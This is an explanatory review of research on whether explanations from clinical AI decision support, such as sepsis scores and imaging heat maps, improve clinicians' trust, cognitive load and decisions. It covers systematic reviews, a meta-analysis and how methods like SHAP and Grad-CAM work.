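# Clinician Trust and Cognitive Load in AI Decision Support: What Reviews and Experiments Find about Transparency and Interpretability

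## AI advice for clinicians and the case for explaining it

AI decision support is software based on machine learning that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. A program derives the software's medical rules from the records of past patients, instead of developers writing them. These rules are often too complex for anyone to follow, so a clinician may know what the software recommends but not why. Many people who build, regulate or write about such software think it should explain its advice. They hope explanations will help clinicians judge the advice with less effort, accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

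A typical use of AI advice is the early detection of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Delays lead to deaths, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota.

Suppose that a doctor in an emergency department opens a patient's record and sees the flag "Sepsis Risk High". The flag comes from Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale on 30 April 2026. The monitor calculates the risk from 115 items in the record and updates it within an hour of new data arriving. In a test at four hospitals, 221 of 1,895 flags (11.7%) came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis (FDA, 2026). The product also offers a summary of factors that may have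 contributed to the flag, but a doctor who sees only the flag has no reasons to check and must examine the patient from scratch, follow the flag, or ignore it.

Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, gives the doctor more information. The doctor orders it, much like a blood test, for a patient already suspected of having sepsis. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a consultancy's transcript of the FDA summary, includes a sample screen with a score of 92 out of 100 and the category "Very High". Below the score are seven measurements that raised it, including a breathing rate of 63 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a temperature of 39.92 °C, and four that lowered it, including the patient's age (56) and a white cell count of 11.5. The screen also shows when staff took each measurement. Albumin, a blood protein, was unavailable, and the software fills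 in an estimate when a measurement is missing.

The doctor can now check the advice. A breathing rate of 63 is about three times the top of the normal adult range, the reading is more than four hours old, and counting again takes a minute. The doctor may also wonder why a white cell count at the upper edge of normal, which might look like a sign of infection, lowered the score.

### The main forms of advice

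Sepsis warnings are one example of risk scores and alerts. Other software analyzes images. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes neural networks that sort brain scans into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Some systems recommend treatment. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* (2023) covers one that helps a team decide whether to implant a heart pump in a particular patient.

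Assistants built on large language models, which produce text, are the most recent of the main forms of AI decision support. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe uses that include summarizing patient records, answering clinical questions and supporting differential diagnosis (the weighing of several possible diseases). They also describe agents that retrieve evidence and select tests over several steps. The form of the advice affects how it is explained. An image reader can highlight a region of the scan and a risk score can come with a list of measurements, whereas a language model writes its reasons as prose, in the same fluent style as its answer.

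### Terms that need keeping apart

*Transparency* is any disclosure about an AI system, such as its training data, its error rates or the reasons for one output. The ImmunoScore screen has two kinds of disclosure. A link headed "How does it work and what does it mean?" leads to a page that explains how the developers built and tested the software, which helps a doctor judge the tool in general. The screen also has a list of measurements, which concerns only the current patient.

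An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) studied a hospital that once had such a model, a sepsis alert that appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. A nurse could have redone that calculation by hand, but not the ImmunoScore's, which averages the output of 1,000 decision trees. The ImmunoScore therefore relies on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an output that a separate method produces after an opaque model has made it. The method estimates how much each measurement raised or lowered the score. These contributions sum to the difference between the patient's score and the average score in the training data. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Hildt notes that neither explainability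 nor its near-synonyms have a settled definition.

*Trust* is a clinician's attitude towards the AI, and *reliance* is what the clinician does with its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and they measure reliance by behaviour, such as a changed diagnosis. *Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention.

Trust, reliance, understanding and cognitive load can vary separately at the bedside. A doctor who has little trust in the sepsis flag may still rely on it and give antibiotics, because a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary dose. A colleague may trust the ImmunoScore but hold off treatment after finding that the breathing rate was a typing error. Another doctor may understand the list of eleven measurements and trust the software less because of the white cell count. The list, with its times, also takes more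 attention to read than a three-word flag, even if it later saves the doctor a search through the record.

### The argument in five premises

The case for explanations runs from the software to the patient's treatment in five steps, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. **The explanation shows what drove the advice.** If breathing rate stands among the measurements that raised the score, it must really have raised it. The name for this property is *faithfulness*. It is open to doubt wherever a second method has to approximate what the first one did.

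2. **The clinician can understand the explanation without too much effort.** Reading the list is the easy part. The doctor must also grasp that "lowering risk" means lowering it relative to an average patient in the training data, and must do so with other patients waiting.

3. **Understanding brings trust into line with how reliable the advice is.** This can mean less trust as well as more. The FDA summary that Innolitics transcribed cautions that the score is not a probability. In the main analysis of the validation study, 23 of the 33 patients in the "Very High" category had sepsis, about 70%, so a doctor who reads 92 as a 92% chance trusts the number too much. For the Bayesian Health monitor, well-matched trust would treat a flag as a reason to look at the patient and expect most flags to come to nothing.

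4. **Well-matched trust makes the clinician accept right advice and reject wrong advice.** Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. Accepting wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*. The step is a larger one than it looks. A doctor may know that seven in ten "Very High" patients have sepsis and still have no idea whether this patient is one of the other three. For that, the explanation has to look different, in a way the doctor can recognise, when the advice is wrong.

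5. **All this holds in routine care.** Volunteers in an experiment read what the experimenter puts before them. A doctor on a night shift may never open the page with the reasons.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Comparing clinicians with and without explanations tests the premises together, or at least the first four, but if decisions do not improve, the comparison alone cannot show whether the explanations were misleading or nobody had time to read them. Finding the premise that failed requires separate measurements of understanding, effort, trust and behaviour. For the same reason, a higher score on a trust questionnaire is weak support for the argument. It does not establish even the third premise unless the advice deserved the extra trust.

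### Who makes the argument

Developers tend to treat explaining a model, gaining clinicians' trust and improving care as a single step. CLP's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*, which announces the ImmunoScore's authorisation, describes the view into the model as "critical to build trust and intuition with clinicians" and then moves directly to faster treatment decisions and improved outcomes.

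Ethicists make a broader case for explanations. The reasons Hildt collects include detecting errors and bias, but also accountability, the clinician's autonomy and the patient's informed consent. On this view, a clinician who is given no reasons can only accept or reject the output, and it seems unfair to blame them for harm from advice they could not assess. Part of this case does not depend on explanations improving decisions. For example, a patient diagnosed with early Alzheimer's disease may have a claim to hear the grounds for the diagnosis even if hearing them would not change the treatment. Other writers doubt that explanations are needed for quality, trust or autonomy, and Hildt attributes the stalemate between the two camps partly to a lack of empirical data.

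US law reflects this argument. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes one condition: clinicians must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. According to the training provider CITI Program, FDA says software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because clinicians lack the time for such a review. The agency also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that FDA sees a particular danger of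 this when time is short. The safeguard is poorly suited to sepsis, where hours matter, because it requires time for review.

Clinicians also ask for reasons. In the interviews reported in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, physicians and nurses wanted to learn how developers had built the model and which factors went into its predictions. They wanted to be taught this before the system went live, so they were asking for transparency about the tool in general as much as for an explanation of each alert.

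Much of the recent literature calls its approach "human-centred", meaning that it focuses less on what a method can extract from the model than on what a particular user can do with that information. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* included only studies that involved clinicians or other end-users in designing or evaluating the software, which excluded purely technical reports. Users' needs differ, as Hildt's example of software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest shows. Any explanation would have to appear at once and let the dispatcher see at a glance whether it was plausible. A neurologist examining a brain scan has more time, and needs reasons that can be passed on to the patient. A human-centred account therefore gives most of its attention to the second and fifth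 premises, on effort and routine care, which a technical account of explanation methods can easily leave out.

### Single studies, counts and pooled effects

One experiment tests one piece of software on one group of clinicians, and its result may depend heavily on chance or on the cases the researchers picked. A systematic review tries to gather all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance, so that reviewers can't just choose the ones they like. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* began with a search of five databases, which returned 19,874 records, or 17,247 without duplicates. Two researchers independently screened these by title and abstract, which left 67 articles to read in full, and 20 of them met the criteria.

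A review's conclusion depends heavily on how the reviewers combine the studies. The simplest method is to count how many studies found that explanations helped and how many did not. Counting gives a study of 15 doctors the same weight as a study of 500, ignores the size of each effect, and usually treats "no statistically significant difference" as "no difference".

Pooling, or meta-analysis, puts the effects on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to more precise studies. In the basic version, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision. Suppose three invented experiments find that explanations raise diagnostic accuracy by 8, 6 and 7 percentage points, with standard errors of 5, 4 and 4. None of the results is statistically significant alone, so a count of significant results would be zero out of three. But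 the weighted average is a gain of 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 11.7, which is fairly good evidence of a benefit. A count can also make a benefit look more important than it is, because several very large studies can all find significant gains that are too small to matter to any patient.

Pooling has its own weakness, which is that the average means little unless the studies measured much the same thing. Averaging trust scores, reading times and rates of correct diagnosis together, for example, would produce a meaningless number. If the true effect also varies between settings, reviewers can use a random-effects model, which allows for that variation and usually gives a wider interval, but the average may still not fit any actual hospital well. Both methods are affected by gaps in the published record, where experiments that found no effect are less likely to appear.

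## What the systematic reviews counted

Reviewers who have counted the studies disagree on whether explanations help clinicians. In the most favourable count, clinicians made better decisions with explanations in about two thirds of the studies. In a stricter count, the share was well under half. A meta-analysis of studies mostly from outside medicine found almost no average gain in accuracy from adding explanations to AI advice. Much of the disagreement comes from which studies the reviewers included and what those studies compared explanations with.

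### Three reviews and their rules

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, looked only at trust. They searched PubMed and Web of Science on 23 March 2023 and screened 778 articles. To qualify, a study had to present explanations of a machine-learning model to practising clinicians and measure trust or something close to it, such as confidence or the intention to use the software. Of the ten studies that qualified, five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation.

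The ten studies differ in size and method. The smallest had 2 physicians and the largest 295, and one report is unclear about how many clinicians took part. Some measured trust on rating scales and others coded it from interviews. A few hardly test explanations. One of the five favourable results comes from a survey of what 86 British radiographers thought of AI, and one of the three null results comes from a paper that proposed a way of calculating trust and tried it on 2 physicians.

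In the most informative of the ten studies, 223 physicians viewed X-rays with and without annotations marking the relevant area. The annotations made no meaningful difference to the physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. But the 117 who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them, so a review that counts only trust would classify this study as "no effect" and leave out the improvement in accuracy.

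In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined why AI advice sometimes improves clinicians' decisions and sometimes doesn't. Explanation was one of several factors they considered. They searched three databases for papers published between 1 June 2013 and 1 May 2025. Each study needed at least 30 participants, all health professionals with knowledge relevant to the task. A study of six radiologists reading hundreds of scans can measure their performance precisely but reveal little about radiologists in general. The minimum sample size alone excluded 222 papers at the full-text stage. Half of the 45 remaining studies had at least 86 participants.

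Nineteen of the 45 studies examined explanations. Thirteen of these measured performance, usually as diagnostic accuracy. Explanations improved performance in 5, made no difference in 6 and harmed it in 2. Ten of the 19 measured trust or related attitudes, which rose in 4, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 3. Jackson and colleagues write in their abstract that explainable AI "increased clinicians' trust", but it did so in only 4 of those 10 studies. In two of the three studies where trust fell, the drop was appropriate because the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

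The largest of the three reviews, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), searched five databases up to 17 November 2025 and screened 5,687 records. It accepted any peer-reviewed study in English in which at least one clinician helped evaluate the explanations, and 51 qualified. Most of these studies tested heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the model's output.

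Ud Din and colleagues classed the result for each outcome as positive, mixed, absent or negative. They counted only studies that had measured the outcome directly, for instance with a rating scale or a test of accuracy. Understanding improved in 25 of 33 studies, trust rose in 24 of 33 and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two of them found a benefit, and both had used designs meant to make clinicians deliberate rather than ordinary heat maps.

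The table sets the counts side by side. A dash means that the reviewers did not use that category.

| Outcome | Review | Studies | Improved or rose | Mixed | No effect | Worsened or fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Trust and related attitudes | Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
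| Trust | Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy or performance | Jackson and colleagues | 13 | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy or decisions | Ud Din and colleagues | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | Ud Din and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The share of favourable results for accuracy is 68% in the imaging review and 38% in the review with the size rule. For trust, it ranges from 40% to 73%. Safety has the least evidence, although protection against wrong advice is one of the main reasons for wanting explanations. Ud Din and colleagues also counted whether clinicians found the explanations useful for their work, and the result was positive in 20 of 22 studies, so clinicians evidently like explanations more consistently than they benefit from them.

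### Reviews with a wider or different scope

Four other reviews cover related topics, but none settles the question. For *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) selected 31 evaluations published after 2017 in leading conferences and highly ranked journals. They coded clinicians' overall perception as positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none. They also report that explanations often increased cognitive load, which is the subject of a separate review.

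The eleven studies counted as neutral had varied results. In a neurology experiment, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. In another study, explanations for a tool's predictions of a dangerous heart rhythm made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions. A reader who saw only the totals would miss both findings, including the warning in the first.

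The broadest of the four, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without estimating a single effect. It covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. In 53 of them, the software explained its output or displayed its uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that such displays made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy, and 22 reported that the format mattered, with some formats raising cognitive load or encouraging over-reliance. Some studies reported both findings, since the two counts add up to more than 53. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied on questionnaires in which participants reported their own trust.

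Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases on 15 May 2024 and included 82 user studies. They aimed to map which properties of explanations researchers measure and how these properties relate, so they did not count successes. Unlike the other reviewers, they accepted studies of patients and healthy people as well as health professionals, and they required a working AI model. They excluded 19 papers in which a person or a script simulated the AI.

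Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues included, 12 used simulated AI. A simulation lets the experimenter decide when the advice is wrong, which helps in studying over-reliance, but its errors and explanations may not resemble those of a real system.

Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, in *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, reviewed software that works from health records, laboratory values and signals such as heart tracings. The sepsis scores use this kind of data. The imaging review, the largest of the tallies, excludes it and so does not cover lists of measurements such as the ImmunoScore's. Roychowdhury and colleagues found that researchers commonly combine technical measures with questions about trust and usability. They consider the usability of explanations and their fit with clinical work underexplored, and note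 that researchers have no agreed standard for judging an explanation.

These reviews also share some of their evidence. The neurology experiment in Gambetti and colleagues' list also appears among Jackson and colleagues' null results and in the meta-analysis described below. The seven reviews are therefore not fully independent, and two of them may agree partly because they counted the same experiments.

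### Small samples and lenient counting

Jackson and colleagues' minimum sample size explains much of the difference between the two reviews' counts of accuracy. The 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had a median of 10 participants, and 33 of them had 10 or fewer, too few for Jackson and colleagues to include.

A small sample makes a real effect hard to detect. Suppose the effect of explanations on accuracy varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a study of 10 clinicians, the average change would have to reach about 7 points to be significant in a conventional test, compared with about 2 points in a study of 86. If explanations usually have modest effects, most properly conducted tests on 10 clinicians should find no significant effect.

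Few results in the imaging review were null (4 of 34 for decisions, 1 of 33 for trust and none for understanding). Selective publication may be part of the reason. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, because only a large apparent effect can be significant in a small sample.

The way results were counted as "positive" is another part of the reason. In 20 of the studies, clinicians rated the explanations without any comparison condition. If a radiologist gives a heat map four out of five for clarity, that counts as a favourable result for understanding, although nobody knows how the radiologist would have rated the prediction alone. Ud Din and colleagues classified 21 of the 51 studies as recording experts' checks or opinions without measuring whether anyone diagnosed differently. These studies can help a developer judge whether a display is readable, but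 they can't show that an explanation increased understanding or any other outcome.

Sorting results also takes judgement, and Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that other reviewers might classify borderline cases differently. The scope of the review is also slightly unclear, because the study they regard as the most rigorous, which had the largest sample (118 participants), did not use experts.

### Risk of bias

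A study has a high risk of bias if its design, conduct or reporting could have distorted the result. For example, the researchers may not have assigned participants to groups at random, or may have dropped some participants after seeing the data. Reviewers judge this risk with checklists. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated all ten studies they reviewed as having a moderate or higher risk of bias.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low (the figures add up to 52, one more than the number of studies). They automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk. Because their rating partly measures sample size, small samples and high risk of bias are not two separate findings about this literature.

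The eight low-risk studies are less encouraging than the totals. Three give a clear result on diagnosis, and none of these showed a demonstrable gain from explanations. Emergency physicians who saw heat maps during routine work did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. The third study, an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, was counted as favourable even though its explanations added almost nothing.

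### The wrong comparison

The neurosurgeons in that experiment read 25 brain MRI scans first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction plus a heat map made by SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the image, repeats the measurement on slightly altered copies, and averages the results to remove noise.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Gain over the previous condition |
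|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% | – |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% | 5.2 points |
| With the prediction and heat map | 88.5% | 0.8 points |

Accuracy was 6 points higher with explainable AI (the last row) than in the first row, but 5.2 of those points came before any explanation appeared. The heat map added the other 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. If all 35 neurosurgeons read all 25 scans, that is a net gain of about 7 correct answers in 875. The heat map always came last, so even this small gain might be partly due to having another look at the scan. When the heat maps did prompt the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

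Ud Din and colleagues list this experiment among the 23 that found better decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Elsewhere in the review, they note that the heat map added no significant benefit. The problem is their counting rule, which allowed the baseline to be either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. When the baseline is no AI, an explanation can appear to help simply because the AI is reasonably accurate.

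The wider literature has the same problem. In the scoping review by Strong and colleagues, 86 of the 140 studies compared clinicians working alone with clinicians who had AI, and only some of those added other comparisons. Such a study can show whether a hospital should use the software. To learn whether the software should also provide explanations, researchers need to compare two groups who receive the same advice, one with the explanation and one without.

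### The average effect of adding an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 publications, found by searching three databases and following up citations. To be included, a study had to ask participants to make decisions that could be scored as right or wrong, and show them the explanation while they decided. It also needed a separate control group, so that participants could not carry over what they learned in one condition to another.

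Haag expresses the effects in standard deviations, which puts studies with different tasks on one scale:

effect = (average accuracy with explanation − average accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation of participants' accuracy

The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around the average. If participants with AI alone get 75% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.5 would raise the average to 80%. Haag used a version of this effect size called Hedges' g, which corrects for small studies' tendency to overstate the effect.

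AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). Compared with AI advice alone, adding an explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). In the example above, a gain of 0.09 would raise accuracy from 75% to 75.9%, or roughly one more correct decision in every 110. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with an explanation would do better than about 54% of those with AI advice alone, where 50% would mean no difference.

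The two estimates come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other does not give the exact effect of AI alone. Still, the pattern is similar to the neurosurgeons' results: AI and explanation together produced a sizeable gain, but the explanation itself added very little.

The small effect is even smaller in the better studies. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as having a high risk. The main concern was that researchers had not described how they assigned participants to groups or checked that the groups were alike at the start.

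| Studies comparing explained advice with AI alone | Effect of the explanation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

The differences between the groups are larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so slight harm and a small benefit from explanations both remain possible, but a large average benefit in tasks of this kind looks unlikely.

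The result does not depend on any single study, as the estimate stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 when Haag left out each one in turn. About half of the variation between the results exceeded what chance alone would produce, mostly because of five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the results were fairly consistent and averaged 0.10. A standard check found no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results.

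Haag reports that an earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found a small additional effect of explanations over AI alone, but the effect was not statistically significant. The later analysis includes three times as many publications and can detect a smaller effect, so its statistically significant result does not contradict the earlier one.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions, such as the ImmunoScore's list of measurements, added 0.11 standard deviations. Showing similar past cases added 0.07, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change to alter the output, had an effect of −0.02. The differences between the types could be due to chance.

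This is hard to reconcile with the imaging review, in which Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases and counterfactuals show more promise than heat maps. The review included 11 studies of such methods. Its strongest evidence was the experiment with 118 non-experts, which compared counterfactuals with heat maps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those participants may well have preferred the counterfactuals without making better decisions. Medical images may also differ from the tasks in the meta-analysis, so the question remains open, but the case for one type of explanation over another is weaker than the imaging review suggests.

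Explanations could lead people to accept more right advice but also more wrong advice. These effects would partly cancel in an accuracy score averaged over all decisions, so detecting them requires experiments that separate right from wrong advice. Haag's measure also leaves out the time and effort that a decision took.

The meta-analysis included very few clinicians, which is the main reason for caution in applying its results to them. Participants in its studies judged whether mushrooms were edible, whether hotel reviews were fake, whether borrowers would repay a loan and whether strawberries were rotten. Only two of the 27 publications involved a medical task, one on neurological diagnosis and one on insulin doses. The rule requiring separate groups, which would have excluded the neurosurgeon experiment, helps explain the shortage because studies of diagnosis often have the same clinicians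 read cases both with and without AI.

Clinicians might benefit more from explanations than these participants did, because they can notice when a heat map highlights the wrong part of a scan, or less, because experienced doctors need less help reading the case. The closest evidence is Jackson and colleagues' count of results from larger studies of health professionals, which included 5 improvements, 6 null results and 2 harms. That count is compatible with a small average benefit, but without pooled effects it cannot show how large the benefit is.

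## Whether an explanation is true to the model

The first premise, that an explanation shows what drove the advice, is in doubt only for post-hoc explanations, because an interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself. For software that works from a patient's measurements, a post-hoc explanation can be accurate, though it leaves out a good deal. The evidence that explanations are accurate is weaker for scans. Heat maps carry some information about the model, but a clinician can't safely treat one as a record of why the software classified a particular scan as abnormal.

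Researchers seldom check whether an explanation is true to the model. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies of decision support with explanations. Only 16 assessed how well the explanations matched the model, and 10 assessed whether they stayed stable when the input changed slightly.

### How the methods work

A points score is the simplest kind of interpretable model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five yes-or-no items. Two or more earlier arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 adds another, and an age of 40 or over takes one away. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for a local offence, scores 2, and a table converts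 this into a risk of 73.1%. A program chose the items and points from past data. In outline, such a program looks for the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of items

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, an extra item has to cut errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Feature attribution, as in the ImmunoScore's list of measurements, divides a more complex model's output among its inputs. The method Abbas and colleagues found most often is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players.

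Take an invented sepsis model with three inputs: heart rate, age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of sepsis divided by the chance of no sepsis. Before it has any information about the patient, it starts from its average output of −2.0, a risk of 12%. For this patient, lactate adds 1.2, heart rate 0.5 and age 0.1:

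−2.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2

This corresponds to a risk of 45%.

To find these contributions, SHAP reveals the patient's values to the model one at a time and records how far each one moves the output. The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the model treats a high lactate together with a fast heart as especially worrying. Lactate then adds 1.0 if it comes before heart rate and 1.4 if it comes after. SHAP averages over every possible order, and lactate comes first in half of them, so its contribution is 1.2. Heart rate adds 0.3 before lactate and 0.7 after, which averages 0.5. The general formula for the contribution of input *i* is

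φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's average output given only the values of the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in that average from revealing *i*. The sum runs over every possible *S*.

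The number of sets to evaluate grows from eight with three inputs to more than a million with 20, so software often needs shortcuts or estimates. It also has to fill in values for the inputs left out of each set, usually with values from other patients, and this can produce combinations that no real patient has. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, acknowledge that someone could exploit SHAP's weaknesses to produce misleading explanations, and recommend excluding these unrealistic combinations from the calculation.

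For scans, the usual explanation is a heat map, and a common way to make one is Grad-CAM. A neural network that reads images turns the scan into a stack of small grids, each recording where some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

1. It takes the network's score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia.
2. For each grid, it calculates how much the score would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. The average is the grid's weight.
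3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and discards negative values.
4. It stretches the result over the scan and colours it.

The grids can be coarse. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, which made heat maps of chest X-rays with a method closely related to Grad-CAM, used grids of 7 by 7 cells. On a chest film of 35 by 43 cm, each cell covers about 5 by 6 cm, larger than any lung nodule. The smooth colours come from blending neighbouring cells and make the map look more precise than it is.

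If the invented sepsis model warns at 30%, a counterfactual explanation might be that it would not have warned if the patient's lactate had been normal. This describes the model, not the patient's body. A drug that slowed the heart might also bring the score below 30% without affecting the infection.

Some software shows past cases, either those that most resemble the current patient or those that most influenced the output. To find the influential ones, the software estimates, for each training case, how the output would change if that case counted slightly more.

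Concept-based methods use ideas that a clinician would recognise, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray. In TCAV, one such method, researchers collect images with and without the spur and find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. They then measure how often a small step in that direction raises the score for arthritis. The method can test only concepts that researchers have thought of beforehand. Language models can also generate prose explanations, which require different tests.

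### Faithful, plausible and correct

Suppose somebody typed the sepsis patient's lactate as 6.0 when the laboratory had measured 1.0, a normal value. With the right number, the model would have put the risk at 17% instead of 45%. The explanation is still faithful, because lactate did drive the score. It is also plausible, meaning it fits what a clinician expects, since lactate often rises in severe sepsis. But the advice is wrong, and nothing in the list of contributions reveals the error. The list does put lactate at the top, so a doctor who wants to check one number would know to check lactate.

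The three properties can come apart in other ways, as the table shows.

| What drove the output | What the explanation shows | Faithful? | Plausible? | Is the advice right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistyped lactate | Lactate | Yes | Yes | No |
| The fact that a doctor ordered a lactate test | The lactate value | No | Yes | Often |
| The word "portable" printed on an X-ray | The printed word | Yes | No | Often, in that hospital |

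In the middle row, the model has learned that doctors order the test for patients they are already worried about. The last row resembles a real case Rudin recounts, in which a neural network had learned to use the word "portable", a label for the X-ray equipment. Staff tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word predicts illness even though it isn't a sign of any disease.

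A clinician at the bedside can directly judge only whether an explanation is plausible. A clinician who infers from a sensible explanation that the model is reasoning sensibly would be wrong in the middle row. One who also infers that the advice is right would be wrong in the first row.

Faithful explanations can also be incomplete. A doctor who spots the lactate error might subtract its 1.2 from the total, which gives −1.4, or 20%. With a normal lactate, the model actually gives 17%, because heart rate adds only 0.3 when lactate is not raised. The list does not show this interaction, and a model without it could have produced the same list.

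### Heat maps compared with radiologists' markings

The most common numerical check on a heat map is whether it matches the location of the abnormality. Radiologists outline the abnormal area, and researchers calculate the overlap by dividing the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area they cover together, so perfect agreement scores 1. A looser test, the pointing game, checks only whether the hottest point on the map falls inside the outline.

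Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a large early comparison of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. The researchers compared the maps with outlines by two radiologists, and used three other radiologists as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 24% lower than the benchmark's. The gap was 76% for lung lesions, and the methods did worst on small or irregular abnormalities. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, told Harvard Catalyst that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

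Some newer results are better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images. It also reports a pointing-game score of 0.91, which means that the hottest point on the map lay outside the tumour in about 80 images, although the researchers counted only three to five lesions as missed or poorly highlighted.

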